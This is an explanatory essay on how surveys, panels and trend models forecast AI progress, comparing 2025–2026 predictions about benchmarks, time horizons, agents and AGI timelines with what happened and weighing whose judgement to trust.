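One-off surveys are cheap and can reach thousands of people, but the answers depend heavily on who responds. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey by the AI Digest, which recruited most of its 421 respondents through its own newsletter and the social network X. Of the 73% with some experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The respondents probably follow AI news closely and expect faster progress than most researchers do.

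The Forecasting Research Institute instead surveys the same people repeatedly, which shows whether they change their minds. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have predicted geopolitical events very accurately for years, though that accuracy may not extend to AI. "Expert" is a broad term here too. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks.

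Trend-based models make their assumptions visible, but a few of those assumptions can determine the result. The AI Futures Project used METR's time horizons to predict when there would be an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon this would require, or whether any would be enough. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, as he estimates, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

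Their newer method starts from how much AI speeds up software engineers. If engineers work u times as fast with AI, the forecasters assume that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate, so a speed-up of 1.5 times would grow to 2, then 3, then 5. This method doesn't require choosing a time horizon, but it needs accurate figures for the speed-up, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

Individual predictions can draw on private knowledge, but many are vague or come from people with something to sell. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive within five years. AGI is roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* objected that company heads need to give short timelines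 to attract investment. That is a reason to discount their predictions, though it doesn't show by how much.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. A footnote instead sets the standard at top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

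The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

News reports often leave out the assumption, which makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. Half of an 80% chance is 40%, so these answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance would reach 50% sometime in the 2050s or early 2060s. These figures are approximate because the medians come from different people's answers.

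Asking forecasters what the panel will agree on avoids an argument about whether AGI has arrived, but the answers are easy to misreport. Someone who expects a quarter of the panel to choose a scenario might answer "25%" even if they think the scenario is almost impossible. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report *Introducing LEAP* after critics found an error involving a question of this kind.

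In August, Anthropic compared its staff's expectations of AI with the public's. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

For the two polls, Anthropic questioned 1,334 of its own staff and a polling company questioned 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel, according to a Korean summary, Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Only the public could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. The researchers excluded those answers, so the 39% represents only about 31% to 34% of everyone who answered. When the pollsters repeated the question in September, the figure rose to 44%.

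Anthropic's staff use the best models every day, so they know more about what AI can do in their own work. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and many of the staff have a financial stake in Anthropic's success. Their work includes a lot of programming, where agents are strongest, so their expectations for their own jobs are a poor guide to other people's jobs.

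In November, the AI Futures Project published the earliest forecast dates, mainly in response to METR's report on faster research at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the scenarios that matched METR's estimate.

In August, the chance of an acceleration as large as the one they now infer was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of that model. They reasonably conclude that the model was wrong, but such a surprising result is also a reason to doubt their estimate, especially since METR would not have been surprised by a much smaller acceleration.

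### How much depends on the milestone

| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 80% success on software tasks of 8 hours or more | 2028 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2030 |
| Public, spring 2026 | The same | 2037 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| Anthropic staff, August 2026 | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% say yes |
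| US adults, August 2026 | The same | 39% say yes |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

The same experts gave 2030 for a milestone that covers only software and allows one failure in five, and 2050 for one that covers every desk job. Either date could appear in a headline about what experts expect from "AI".

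Anthropic's percentages show how many staff think an outcome is more likely than not, rather than how likely they think it is. If 91% of staff each think a Nobel-level discovery is slightly more likely than not, the group's average probability could be little more than 50%. The question was also about what AI will be able to do, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

But differences between the milestones don't explain the whole disagreement. The AI Futures Project defines AI that can automate all white-collar work as better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. That is at least as demanding as the institute's definition of AGI, apart from the institute's conditions on price and commercial availability. Yet the AI Futures Project gives it roughly even odds within about a year, while the median expert gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. The panel answered before METR's report on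 Anthropic, which may explain some of the gap, but the gap is so large that the forecasters must also disagree about how the world works.

The AI Futures Project expects automated research to speed up further research until AI can do nearly everything. Forecasters can accept METR's time horizons and still expect that to happen decades later than the project does, if they doubt that agents' skill at checkable tasks extends to judgement or think the need for experiments and computing power will limit progress.

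### What past forecasts got wrong

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Todd includes his own forecasts, which were more optimistic than most on the two benchmarks below.

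| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics (Todd) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, difficult programming problems (Todd) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI (most forecasters) | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

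In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate already close to that level, 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a question about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. He now writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

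Todd's review is biased toward finding forecasts too low, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can be shown to be too low in September but can't be shown to be too high until December. The misses also aren't independent, since the same improved models raised scores in both mathematics and programming. But neither problem can explain a score of 94% where he had predicted 32%.

His finding also doesn't apply to the AI Digest's respondents, who were unusually optimistic about the speed of AI progress and forecast most 2025 benchmark results well.

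| End of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
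| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

OpenAI announced o3 around the time of the survey, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so anyone who responded after the announcement had much less progress to predict. Even so, the respondents' forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's August 2025 forecast for the end of 2026.

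Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. They had chosen 2027 for the scenario because they thought it was the most likely year for AGI, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen good arguments that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. The best model then had a horizon of a little over two hours, and METR's estimates passed eight hours about six months later.

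Company leaders were also too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. He estimates that what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. That delay is minor for a six-month prediction, but applying the same ratio to the 2025 predictions of AGI within five years gives a range from 2030 to 2040.

Researchers have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a 2016 survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, their forecasts looked about right overall. The recent underestimates may therefore reflect an unusually fast period, and applying the same correction to every future forecast could put milestones too early.

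### Cotra's forecast and its revision

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 illustrate that risk. She had placed third among the AI Digest's 421 forecasters for 2025. In January, she forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. METR's long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours, and she added a few hours in case the faster recent trend continued. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours.

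Cotra noted that, of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. With ten months of progress still to come, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess was that the task length at which agents succeed half the time would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months would require that length to double every 3.3 months.

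METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to Cotra's first forecast, though it comes from different tasks. She may have revised that forecast in response to a measurement that was too high. Growing from 12 hours to 27 in nine months means one doubling every 7.7 months, less than half as fast as the trend METR reported. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours 20 minutes, the lowest of Barry's alternative estimates, the doubling time would be about 3.8 months, close to METR's 3.6.

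### The year of agents and the decade of agents

Predictions that agents would work like employees were less accurate than predictions about benchmarks. The website of AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) tracks a prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that agents might join the workforce in 2025. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, names OpenAI's Greg Brockman among those who called 2025 the "year of agents".

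Most agents in use that year did not work like employees. The agents Pan and colleagues studied usually took no more than about ten steps before a person intervened. Few business leaders fully trusted agents to run core processes alone. A weaker version of the prediction, that some companies would start to get real work from agents, came true in programming.

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Tesla, said this would be the decade of agents. In the interview, which Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he described an agent as something like an employee or intern. He used Claude and Codex daily and found them impressive, but he wouldn't give them an employee's work because he thought they lacked intelligence, were poor at using computers and couldn't keep learning from what people told them. He expected fixing these problems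 to take about ten years, an estimate based on intuition from some 15 years in the field.

Willison (2025), a programmer, had accepted 2025 as the year of agents. The next day he pointed out that Karpathy was using a different definition of "agent". Agents arrived in 2025 if the word means a program that uses tools to complete a task, as Willison defined it, but not if it means an AI colleague that learns the job and needs little supervision, as Karpathy did.

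Programming changed quickly after the interview. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) dates the change to November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 made coding agents "reliable enough to use on a day-to-day basis". OpenAI now has what it calls an automated research intern, but people still define its tasks and often have to step in. Agents still do not meet Karpathy's actual standard outside narrow kinds of work, but it was wrong to conclude from the interview that they would stay marginal for years.

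He also gave a reason based on reliability, calling progress a "march of nines" in a passage quoted in *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*. Going from 90% to 99% takes as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%, and his team at Tesla added two or three nines in about five years. At that pace, a decade would add four to six more. Agents could improve faster than self-driving cars because their mistakes usually do less harm. At METR's current doubling time, Ord's constant-failure model implies about one extra nine a year. Nobody has measured agents at high enough reliability to tell which pace is closer.

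### Whose judgement to trust on which question

Todd gives two reasons why he and others underestimated benchmark scores. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly a low score can rise. If the odds of a correct answer double every three months, a score of 2% rises to about 4% after three months, 25% after a year and 84% after two years. Someone who expected the score to keep rising by two points a quarter would predict about 18% after two years.

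Workplace forecasts have a mixed record. Forecasters underestimated how much companies would spend on AI and, by a smaller margin, what share of their work employees would do with it. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on overall employment or economic output by now. Companies can buy agents much faster than they can reorganise around them. A study listed by AI Forecast Ledger in October found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people couldn't review the code fast enough.

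A correct forecast of little economic change over 18 months is weak evidence of skill at predicting such change. National employment and output rarely change dramatically in that time, so someone who knew nothing about AI could have made the same forecast. Its success doesn't show that the people who expected little change will be right about the next ten years.

People who follow benchmark results closely and extend the recent trend have made the best forecasts of scores a year ahead. People who have deployed agents in hospitals or banks, and economists who study how companies adopt technology, are better sources on how quickly those institutions will change. AI company staff know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but not about how hospitals make decisions.

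Superforecasters' past caution is no longer a good reason to adjust their forecast dates. Over nine months, they raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and their dates are now earlier than the experts'. They forecast 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2028, which may still be too late. The best 50% time horizon METR has measured corresponds to an 80% horizon of about five and a half hours, which would reach eight hours in early 2027 at the current pace.

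No group's AGI forecasts have earned much trust. Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later. Accuracy on next year's scores therefore doesn't help anyone choose between AGI forecasts of 2027 and 2050. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher can be clearly tested by the end of 2027, but if no such system exists by then, the panel's median of 2050 could still be far too early or far too late.
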